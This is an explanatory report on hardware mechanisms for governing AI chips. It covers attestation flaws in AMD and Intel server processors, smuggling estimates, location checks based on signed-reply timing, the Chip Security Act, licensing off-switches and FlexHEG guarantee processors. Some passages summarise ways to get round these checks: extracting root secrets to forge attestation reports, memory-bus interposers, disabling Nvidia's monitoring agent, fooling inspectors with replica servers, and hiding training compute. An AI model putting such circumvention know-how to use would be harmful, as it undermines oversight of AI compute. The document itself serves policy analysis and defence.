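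This works only if the root secret stays secret. In 2021 AMD disclosed a flaw in Milan's fixed start-up program, and Shen and Qin later used it to run their own code on the chip's security processor. They then found that AMD had prevented software from reading the fuses that hold the root secret but had not properly prevented it from changing them, which was enough to recover the secret. With it they could calculate the key for any version and sign reports for firmware the server was not running.

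They told AMD about the second flaw in April 2026. AMD replied that it did not need to act, since the attack depended on the flaw it had already disclosed. But AMD had responded to that earlier flaw by releasing newer firmware with a version number that customers could check, and an attacker with the root secret can forge that number.

*Mior* (2026) describes another attack on SEV-SNP that needs only software. The attack reroutes data inside the chip, so that the security processor's instructions for setting up memory protection go to a device the attacker controls. The set-up appears to succeed, but the protection is missing, and the attacker can read customers' memory or forge attestation reports.

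### Physical access and the owner

Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 attacks by saying they had never promised to stop someone with physical access. Intel (2025) pointed out that it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, and it did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel gave the same answer in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD announced no plans for a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and it took the same position on attacks that redirect memory addresses in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

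This is a reasonable answer for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company. The company locks its buildings and would lose business if its technicians were caught spying on customers. The bank mainly wants protection from hackers and other customers on the same server. Even so, De Meulemeester and colleagues note that a dishonest technician, a supplier or a government with a legal order could get the brief access that DDRop requires.

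The answer does not help when the owner is the adversary, because the server is in the owner's building. Some blockchain networks already face this problem, since anyone, anywhere, can join with a machine that presents a valid attestation report. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from one such network, Secret, whose currency had a market value of $57 million. They also showed that a dishonest operator on another, BuilderNet, could use private information to trade ahead of others without being detected. A government checking how a foreign company used its AI chips would be in the same position as these networks.

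Intel advises people who rely on attestation to consider how well each machine is physically protected, and suggests that operators prove which machines they control. This proof identifies the operator, but the person checking must still decide whether to trust that operator. Ansari argues that hardware for enforcing AI treaties need not be tamper-proof if it reliably shows tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. Attestation alone does not meet even this lower standard, because a server with an interposer can still produce a valid report.

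### Updates, revoked keys and new chips

Manufacturers can often repair flaws in firmware with an update. In February 2025 Google disclosed that AMD's processors used an insecure hash when checking the signatures on updates to their internal code, so an attacker could load his own code. AMD issued corrected firmware with a higher version number. An owner who wants to cheat has no reason to install an update, but attestation lets the other party refuse service until he does. This is an advantage over a console or disc player that never goes online. Refusing service works only while the version number in the attestation report is reliable, and it no longer is for a Milan processor whose root secret someone has extracted.

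When a key leaks, the maker can revoke its certificate, but like AACS LA it first has to know which key leaked. Revocation also works badly when a whole generation of chips has the same flaw. AMD cannot tell from a report whether someone has extracted a particular Milan chip's secret, so to be safe a customer would have to reject every Milan processor, including those of honest owners. Several blockchain networks are taking the opposite approach and accepting only machines in known data centres or on a list of approved processors. A key stolen from any other machine is then useless, but someone has to visit or otherwise vouch for the machines on the list.

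Other weaknesses are in the hardware. No update can change Milan's fixed start-up program. Shen and Qin recommend that future chips block any change to the fuses holding the root secret. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not fix the memory encryption in its current processors with an update. Its newer Xeons have an optional mode that checks the encrypted data for tampering, which offers some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But even in that mode, DDRop could forge the measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine.

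An enclosure around the processor and its memory would keep interposers out if it held. Chip makers are also adding some physical protection to the silicon itself. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is protecting its new Versal chips against attacks from the back of the chip, but these are programmable chips, not the server processors that the interposers defeated. Baker and colleagues warn that AI chips with insecure attestation may have to be replaced before governments can rely on them to verify an agreement. Replacement server processors would need to encrypt a terabyte or more of memory non-deterministically and reject old data replayed by an attacker. Chuang and colleagues say this still needs research.

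## Checking where an AI chip is

The United States has required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rule still applies after a chip's first sale, so a company in Malaysia that buys one may not send it on to China without a licence. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case for chips no more powerful than Nvidia's H200, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed that limit.

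Exporters check their buyers against an official list of banned organisations, but this check is easy to evade. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that a smuggler can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may take years to uncover what it does. Officials also cannot reliably find out who holds a chip after it is exported.

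Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most thorough public estimate of smuggling. It estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved computing power equal to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, roughly a third of the country's total. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

This figure combines two estimates. The first starts from indictments and news reports, which allege a total of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false claims, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the total, but the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent, which is the main reason the range is so wide. The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by what each one sells. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000.

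CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 169,000. But Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Customs figures are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

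### Timing a signed reply

An AI chip that can sign messages can also give evidence of its location, because its reply takes time to travel. The check needs a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark:

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature with the chip's public key.
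4. Half the elapsed time, multiplied by the speed of the signal, gives the greatest possible distance to the chip.

If a signal travels at speed v and the round trip takes time t, the reply comes from at most vt/2 away. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply after a 10 ms round trip over fibre comes from at most 5 × 200 = 1,000 km away. Radio signals travel at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious checker would allow for 5 × 300 = 1,500 km.

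The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours, network equipment delays messages and the chip needs time to sign. The chip's owner can make it seem even farther away by adding more delay, but he can't make a signal travel faster than light. He also can't prepare the answer in advance, because he doesn't know the random number.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore checks a chip in a data centre just across the border in Malaysia. The nearest part of China's main territory, the island of Hainan, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 ms. If the chip replies in 10 ms, it can't be in Hainan or anywhere farther north, which is enough to rule out China without identifying the building.

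Timing a chip's replies works less well close to the border. Hanoi is only about 150 km from China, so a landmark there would have to get the chip's reply within a millisecond to show that the chip was not in China. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), a design for checking where websites are hosted, cites research showing that the edge of the network adds about 5 ms. Even if the chip were next door to the landmark, a 5 ms reply would only show that it was within 750 km. A landmark inside the data centre would avoid most of the delay, but the owner could tamper with it.

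Using several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must be where the circles around them overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also describes software that searches for the position that best fits all the measured delays. This estimate is more precise but less secure, because an owner can shift it by delaying some replies more than others.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that an owner could also use private fibre to make a chip seem closer than it is. This works against a checker who assumes ordinary internet speeds. If messages on a route normally cover 100 km per millisecond, a 10 ms round trip suggests a distance of 500 km, but a chip on a direct private cable could be 1,000 km away. A checker who uses the speed of light avoids this mistake but gets a larger circle of possible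 locations.

### The key has to stay in the chip

A smuggler in Shanghai could put a small computer next to the Singapore landmark to answer for his chip. Without the chip's private key, the computer would have to forward the random number to Shanghai and wait for the signature, and the delay would show that the chip was far away. But if the computer had a copy of the key, it could sign the number immediately, and the landmark would measure the distance to the computer instead of the chip.

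In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore regard protecting the private key as the main security problem for this kind of check. Researchers have already extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD server processors. If each AI chip has its own key, the cost of extracting one (m in the earlier formula) determines whether the trick is worthwhile.

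Epoch AI's list of cases gives some idea of how high that cost would have to be. One dealer sold about 2,000 chips, worth around $50 million at the manufacturer's prices, for $103 million. The difference is about $26,500 a chip, before the smuggler's other expenses. A method that extracted keys for $1,000 each would use up less than 4% of that difference.

Someone who took over a landmark could also report false times without touching a chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest dense networks of landmarks near high-risk countries, and a central register that ties each chip to one location. They estimate that the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and that developing the chips' firmware would cost less than $1 million. The higher annual figure is half a per cent of the value of the hardware in the largest alleged smuggling case, which was $2.5 billion.

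### GPS, paperwork and inspections

A chip could instead carry a GPS receiver, which works out its position from satellite signals. But those signals are weak, and anyone with the right transmitter can imitate them. In a data centre, the owner would also control the aerial, which would make it easier to feed the receiver false signals. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed protection against such spoofing as unsolved in 2024.

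The simplest way to locate a chip is to ask its owner, but the owner can lie. Inspectors can visit, but they need to know that the machines they see are genuine. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that US authorities arrested the co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues in March 2026. Prosecutors accuse them of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Avellar and Grunewald write that the men allegedly fooled inspectors by filling the racks with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

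Avellar and Grunewald rate several methods for their effectiveness:

| Method | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Low | Companies can forge papers or hide behind other firms |
| Inspecting the site | High | Visits are expensive, and replicas may fool inspectors |
| Inspecting by video | Medium | AI can generate a false picture |
| Asking for random chips back | High | Owners may swap serial numbers |
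| Timing signed replies | High | It works only while the chip is running and connected |

The least familiar of these methods is asking for chips back. An official would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, too little time to bring them back from China unnoticed. If 10 per cent of a company's chips were missing, 30 requests would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1 per cent were missing, the chance would fall to 26 per cent. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake chip.

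### Prototypes and Nvidia's software

Engineers have built a basic version of the timing check for Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Two sources told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, uses something similar to track its own AI chips and protect them from theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). Alphabet runs its own data centres, though, so it need not worry about the owner deceiving it.

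In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software that it now offers free to data-centre customers as Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a program called an agent on each server. Nvidia says the agent reports power use, temperature, errors and how heavily the chips are used. The software also uses attestation to check each chip's firmware, but only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, not on the H100 or H200.

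According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a feature that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Tom's Hardware reported that the feature would appear first on Blackwell chips, and that China's main cybersecurity regulator had summoned Nvidia to answer questions about verification functions.

Fleet Intelligence would not stop a smuggler, because the customer controls it. By default, its agent reports on the chips' health every minute, lists the chips every hour and runs attestation once a day. Nvidia's *Configuration* guide has separate settings for turning off the list and the attestation. Nvidia's *Usage* guide explains how to stop the agent or remove its login details, after which it sends Nvidia nothing. The customer also self-reports which "compute zone" a server is in, using an optional label that he can change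 or delete.

Honest customers may still find the software useful for showing where their chips are. If they all used it, firms that refused would stand out. But while the service is optional, a smuggler could refuse without consequence by giving a plausible reason.

### What a check would catch

A compulsory timing check would have been useful in the Super Micro case, since a replica with no working chip inside cannot sign anything. It might also have exposed a smuggler, described by CNAS, who installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data centre to satisfy inspectors and then shipped them to China. A single check would have missed this, but daily checks would have shown that the chips had stopped responding or were responding from too far away.

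A missing reply is harder to interpret than a late one. A chip may stop answering because a smuggler has disconnected it, because it has failed, or because its owner keeps sensitive work off the internet. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which technicians replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, about 450 chips in a group of 100,000 would stop answering each year for innocent reasons. Chips in a crate or a warehouse cannot answer either, so chips that a smuggler diverts before installation produce no suspicious reply, because they have never answered.

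A chip that fails the check in Shanghai still computes as fast as before, unless the manufacturer has also built in a way to disable it. Investigators can question the buyer and exporters can refuse to sell him more chips, but they have to act before he sets up another shell company. The check largely can't cover chips already in China, because their owners have no reason to install new firmware that reports the chips' location.

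A location check also doesn't identify who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia over the internet, and every chip involved would pass the check.

### The Chip Security Act

A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025. Reuters (2025) reported that the bill would require chip makers to build location-verification technology into a chip before exporting it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version unanimously in March 2026.

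The committee's text leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department. A "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's site also count. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspections, written assurances from companies, and signals from the chips. Commerce could therefore satisfy the Act without requiring any change to a chip. The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has diverted the chip, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law.

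In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) compares the committee's deadlines with those in the original bill. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the provisions at length.

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism for exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Set rules for reporting diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
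| Assess stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Require the stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

The first two periods and the time for the assessment all start on the day the Act becomes law. If that happened in December 2026, exporters might not need a basic mechanism until December 2027, or a stronger one until December 2030, though Commerce could move faster. Commerce could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, but the Act does not require it to.

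Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because it allows inspections on a predictable schedule. An owner who knows the date can prepare, as the men in the Super Micro case allegedly did. The reporting rule is stricter. Whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still where it should be, companies would have a reasonable time to check for faults and would then have to tell Commerce.

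Supporters tried to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 3 December, Political Wire reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had signalled support for a group of chip restrictions (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

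The defence bill that a senior House Republican released on 8 December contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Shepardson and Freifeld do not say how closely these requirements follow the committee's version of the Chip Security Act. The bill would also make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips, a rule that a location check cannot enforce. The House could vote on the bill that week, but it was not law as of 8 December.

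### Whether the checks are feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the Act in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's summary of a November interview with MIT Technology Review, Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could carry out the measures. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this."

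Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed chips, so he is unlikely to have misunderstood the engineering. But he wants the Act to pass, and he said Nvidia never put anything in writing. The company did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account.

Other evidence supports Foster's claim that the timing check can be built. The H100 prototypes exist, and Nvidia is developing its own check. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Act, quotes Nvidia as saying that location verification in software is "technically feasible to develop".

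The industry's objection that the checks are untested is stronger. Nobody has publicly run one on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners were trying to defeat it, and a prototype provides little evidence about false alarms or stolen keys. Trade associations want proof that the technology works at a global scale before the Act takes effect. The Center for AI Safety replies that this demand is circular, since companies cannot prove that without deploying the technology at that scale. A trial on chips sold to a few high-risk countries would avoid this problem. If the trial failed, Commerce could still use inspections to meet the committee's version of the requirement.

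## Licences, off-switches and monitoring processors for AI chips

A location check can show that a chip is in the wrong country but does not stop it from working there. Other controls would limit what a chip can do wherever it is. The simplest is a limit built in at the factory, and chips with such limits are already on sale. The most ambitious, still mainly a proposal, would put a second processor beside the AI chip to check its work against rules agreed by several governments.

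### Limits built in at manufacture

Nvidia designed the H20, a chip for Chinese customers, to stay under the performance limit that American export rules set in 2023. It is much slower than the H100 at the calculations used to train AI models, although its memory is larger and faster.

If a chip maker limits a chip by leaving circuits out, the owner doesn't have to do anything and the chip doesn't check anything while it runs. An attacker therefore has no key to steal and no check to skip, and software cannot add the missing circuits. A chip with a locked capability does have the circuits, so something has to keep them switched off. Intel sells some processors with locked features under the name Intel On Demand, and customers can pay to unlock them later. This kind of limit is only as strong as the method used to disable the circuits. An owner may be able to reverse a firmware setting, but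 would find it far harder to repair a cut connection.

A fixed limit cannot change after the sale. In April 2025 the United States began requiring licences for the H20 too, but this did not slow the H20s already in China. The limit also applies to every customer and use. An owner can partly make up for slow chips by connecting more of them.

The US Commerce Department once raised the idea of restricting connections between AI chips. A chip could exchange data with chips outside an approved group at less than one gigabyte a second, compared with about 900 gigabytes a second between neighbouring H100s. Ansari rates building this limit into the chip as speculative, and notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

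*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes a limit on a chip's performance that someone could turn on and off. Ma and Forzani simulated an A100, an older Nvidia chip, and restricted its cache, a small, fast memory that the processor uses constantly. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed the reading of a prompt by up to 80 per cent but barely affected the writing of an answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond mainly slowed the writing instead. The circuits would be tiny, but nobody has built them into a chip, and Ma and Forzani assume that an attacker cannot alter the hardware. They do not specify who or what would trigger the slowdown.

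### Operating licences

Petrie and colleagues consider a licence that expires the only reliable remote off-switch, because an owner could block an "off" signal from the authorities. Pay-TV subscribers blocked such signals by taping over a contact on their cards.

In the version that uses a random challenge, licensing works like this:

1. The chip generates a random number, and the owner sends it to the licensing authority with the chip's identity.
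2. The authority decides whether the owner may use the chip. If so, it signs a licence for that chip and that number, with an allowance of work or an expiry date.
3. The chip checks the signature with the authority's public key and confirms that the licence matches its identity and its random number.
4. The chip adds the allowance to a counter, which falls as the chip works.
5. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another licence.

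The owner can deliver the licence by any route, including a memory stick, so licensing also works for chips that never go online. An unlicensed chip could also slow down instead of stopping completely. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance, so 10,000 smuggled chips would do the work of 100 licensed ones.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed putting a hardened security module in every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had current firmware and, where required, a valid licence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also recommends licences that disable smuggled chips, in addition to export controls. The licences would reduce the number of working chips smugglers could deliver, but some would still get through.

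### Licensing through a firmware update

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, designed a version for existing chips. Each licence identifies one chip and includes a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor. His example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second about a week. He chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and the aim was only to turn chips on or off. He expected this limited aim to make the firmware simpler than Nvidia's mining limiter, which had to distinguish mining from other work.

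In this version, the chip records the highest serial number it has used and accepts only higher ones, so it does not need a random challenge. But an owner who can restore an old copy of that record can reuse a licence, much as Skorobogatov reset the iPhone's count of wrong guesses. The chip could keep the record in fuses, which nobody can reset, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 spare fuses and one used per licence, each licence would have to last at least 18 days to cover five years. A chip without suitable memory can generate a random challenge each time it starts, but then it cannot start until the authority replies.

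An owner could also save up licences and use them after the authority had stopped issuing new ones. To prevent this, the authority could require a signed report showing that the chip had used its previous licence before it issues another. Flawed firmware is a bigger danger, because if the maker signs even one version with a flaw, owners who never update can exploit it indefinitely. An attacker might also install altered firmware and use a voltage glitch to get it past the signature check, as console hackers did.

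Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version would take six, though he had no access to the chips' internal designs. Public documents suggested that the H100 already had the main security features required. Getting the firmware onto chips that customers already own would be harder. Petrie suggested making the update a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty, but neither would persuade smugglers to install it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that a large share of the world's computing power will remain outside any such system during a long transition, because older chips will keep running.

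### Thousands of small off-switches

A firmware licence depends on a few checks, and an attacker who defeats one of them may unlock the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of independent "security blocks" across the chip. Each block controls a small but essential operation, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right. Each block also generates its own 128-bit random challenge, checks its own licence and keeps its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. If the allowance runs out, the operation stops and the chip's results become useless.

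The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate, that is 36,000 transistors, and the rest of the block is small enough to keep the total under 40,000. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 per cent

of them.

An old licence would be useless because a block would almost never repeat a challenge. If a million chips with 1,000 blocks each received two licences per block every day for five years, they would receive about 3.65 trillion licences in total. There are 2¹²⁸ possible challenges, so the chance that a new one matched any earlier one would be about one in 10²⁶.

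The main benefit of having so many blocks is the higher cost of unlocking each chip, m in the formula F/N + m. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. If bypassing one block took an hour on an ion-beam machine rented at $100 an hour, bypassing 5,000 would take 5,000 hours and cost $500,000, far more than the chip is worth. A glitch that fools one check about one time in a hundred, like those used against the Xbox One, would be of little use against thousands of blocks that check at different, random times.

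This argument assumes that the attacker has to defeat each block separately. If the blocks all share a design flaw, he may be able to use it against every block in every chip. He might also find a route through the chip that no block controls, or tamper with the design before manufacture. Petrie recommends auditing the layout, taking sample chips apart, and mixing several kinds of block so that one flaw would not affect them all.

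One kind would use no cryptography. The factory would store 10,000 random bits in the block and give the authority a copy. Each challenge would require 50 particular bits. An attacker who had recorded 100 monthly licences would know at most 5,000 bits, or half. He would typically know 25 of the 50 bits in a new challenge and have to guess the rest. Trying all 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possibilities at one a second would take about a year. He would need fewer guesses if the block let him keep requesting new challenges until one required mostly bits he knew.

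Petrie's paper presents a design but not a working chip. The blocks would have to go into new AI chips, which take years to develop. A faulty block could also stop a legitimate owner's chip from working.

### Counting computation

Clock cycles show how long a chip has run but not how much computation went into training a particular AI model. Many proposed rules depend on that amount, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators currently rely on developers to report these figures.

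The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and network traffic. Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest way to meter computation but also the weakest against a dishonest owner. Engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and firmware can access them. The security blocks could count the operations they allow, but these blocks would be spread across the chip with no single enclosure to protect them. *Resourced Authority* (2026) points out that a licence has to use a unit the hardware can measure, such as operations or running time, because a chip cannot attest to "compute" in the abstract.

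Even an accurate counter in each chip does not give the right total for a model trained on thousands of chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives an example. Chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. B performs another 1,000 and sends the result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, counting its own work twice.

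The solution is to send a list instead of a single total:

- A sends its result with the list "A: 2,000".
- B adds its own work and returns "A: 2,000; B: 1,000".
- For each chip, A keeps the higher of the two figures it has seen. The list still reads "A: 2,000; B: 1,000", which adds up to 3,000.

A list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, very little compared with the data that such chips normally exchange.

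A developer could still hide work by training a model up to the limit, saving it outside the system and bringing it back as ordinary "data" with a FLOP count of zero. To prevent this, an auditor could inspect incoming data and sign a hash of it, or the system could delay the data's entry. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a three-month delay between runs, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten runs and nine delays, or 27 months of waiting. Small amounts of data could enter freely, but the system would have to keep a running total.

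### FlexHEG: a processor that checks the work

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would combine metering, licensing and other checks in a single device. The idea came from the computer scientist David Dalrymple (davidad). The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) describes a secure processor that could run many kinds of check, so decision-makers could change the rules without changing the hardware. In Dalrymple's original plan, the device would enforce internationally agreed rules by itself, without any authority needing to know who owned it or where it was.

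Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, later concluded that this probably wouldn't be feasible at first. A processor can't determine from a calculation whether someone looking for flaws in a computer system wants to fix them or exploit them. Early devices would also need occasional inspections, so someone would have to keep a list of their locations. The newer plan therefore treats automatic enforcement as optional, and owners could use the same device just to prove what they had done.

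A FlexHEG device has two main parts. The guarantee processor, an auxiliary computer, sits between the AI chip and the outside world. A tamper-responding enclosure surrounds the processor, the chip and the chip's memory. The device takes in data, instructions and signed rules. The guarantee processor checks the work against the rules and can block an operation if the rules allow it to. The device then sends out encrypted results and, if the owner wants one, a signed certificate. The certificate might state that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the model or the exact amount.

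What the guarantee processor can monitor depends on where engineers put it. On the AI chip, it could monitor the chip's internal state, and an attacker would find the signals it received hard to alter, but the chip's maker would have to redesign the chip. In the network card that connects a server to others, it could monitor the data passing between servers and read the AI chip's memory. Another company could make such a card, and data-centre operators could fit it to existing machines. But an attacker might be able to falsify what the card read from memory, because the data would pass through other components first.

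The processor also needs a way to interpret what it sees. It could look for patterns in power use and communication, but these might lead it to block legitimate work or miss a disguised training run. *Technical Options* favours having the developer's software declare each operation as the chip performs it. The guarantee processor would then repeat a random sample of the calculations. It could be much slower than the AI chip and still catch most cheating. Suppose it could repeat one calculation in 192. If the developer had falsely declared 1,000 calculations, the chance of missing all of them would be

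(191/192)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5 per cent.

This works only if the developer cannot predict which calculations the processor will check.

Keeping complete records would be harder. If each chip produced 10 kilobytes of declarations a second, 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte a second, too much for each device to store in full. The devices would have to share the checking and keep summaries. A developer might still evade the checks, for example by training several smaller models separately and combining them later, because no single device could detect that they belonged together.

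If all data has to pass through the guarantee processor, it must keep up with the AI chip. The overhead depends on which connection it guards. By the same estimate that gave 3 per cent for the links between neighbouring H100s, encrypting the slower connection to the rest of the server would take about 0.5 per cent of the chip's computing capacity, and encrypting everything that passes between the chip and its main memory would take about 11 per cent. Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce these figures. The figures cover only encryption, and Ansari notes that nobody has published one for the full overhead of routing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor.

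### How ready the designs are

Ansari rates governance mechanisms on a four-point scale. A "currently deployable" mechanism exists as a prototype or product. A "near-term" one needs engineering but no basic research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but lacks a working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear path to being built.

| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences built on existing security features | Near-term |
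| Licences that resist a state with the chip in its hands | Requires R&D |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

The few known prototypes cover only parts of these designs. *Technical Options* mentions a FlexHEG prototype that monitors a chip through detailed measurements of its power use. These measurements can help identify the type of work the chip is doing, but the prototype falls far short of a processor that checks and controls everything entering and leaving the chip. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) announced a grant round for projects to show that FlexHEG was feasible. Researchers have also used existing confidential-computing hardware to test an AI model without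 showing the model to the tester or the test to the developer.

In January 2024 CNAS estimated that leading chip firms could develop secure on-chip controls in 18 months to four years. Ansari cites the same study as estimating that the controls would then take another four years to become widespread. Even if the firms had started at once, the controls would not have been widespread until some time between mid-2029 and early 2032.

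*Technical Options* reached a similar figure in 2025. It estimated that adding FlexHEG to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones in advanced AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if a manufacturer started work in December 2026, the process would end between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Adding devices to existing servers might take two to four years if it proved straightforward, and a research programme to make this possible would cost $10 million to $100 million. The designers had hoped for large-scale use by 2027, which looks unachievable given Ansari's ratings.

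### Who signs the licences

*Resourced Authority* argues that whoever holds the key that signs the licences is the real authority. If one government held the key, decisions would be quick, but foreign buyers would depend on that government's goodwill to keep their data centres running. Petrie thought chip makers should not decide who gets a licence, because refusing customers could damage their reputation, but they could still deliver licences that a regulator had signed. Under the firmware scheme, a maker would still have great power, since it could sign new firmware that ignored the licences.

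Several states could share control of a chip by each holding a key. The chip would accept a licence or a new set of rules only if enough of them had signed it. If six of nine votes were needed, a state with three votes could not stop the other six from adopting a rule that slowed down the type of chip it used most. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) therefore expect major powers to insist on a veto. A veto would make the rules harder to abuse, but it would also let the state most willing to take risks block any new restriction.

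States would also have to trust the device that counts the signatures. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification. Every device would contain both processors and would lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could then secretly use a back door in its own processor. If one processor added 5 per cent to the cost of an AI chip, two might add 10 per cent.

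### If the key is stolen, misused or unavailable

A thief who stole the only signing key could write unlimited licences for every chip that accepted it. Having thousands of security blocks on each chip would not help, because every block would accept the forged licences. In Petrie's 2025 design, the public key is part of the chip's permanent circuitry, which prevents an owner from substituting his own key but also prevents the authority from changing it after a theft. In the firmware version, the maker could issue an update with a new key, but an owner with the stolen key could keep the old firmware and sign his own licences.

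The main protection is therefore to require several keys. If a chip needs signatures from two of three regulators, a thief has to steal two keys, and the system still works if one regulator loses its key. Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not affect them all.

Even without a theft, an authority could refuse a licence for political reasons. The designers of FlexHEG suggest giving chips a minimum level of function that no authority could ever take away. For example, an unlicensed chip might still work in a small group, or run models that the authorities had already approved as safe. But the minimum would have to be right from the start, because the authorities could not force owners to install a correction.

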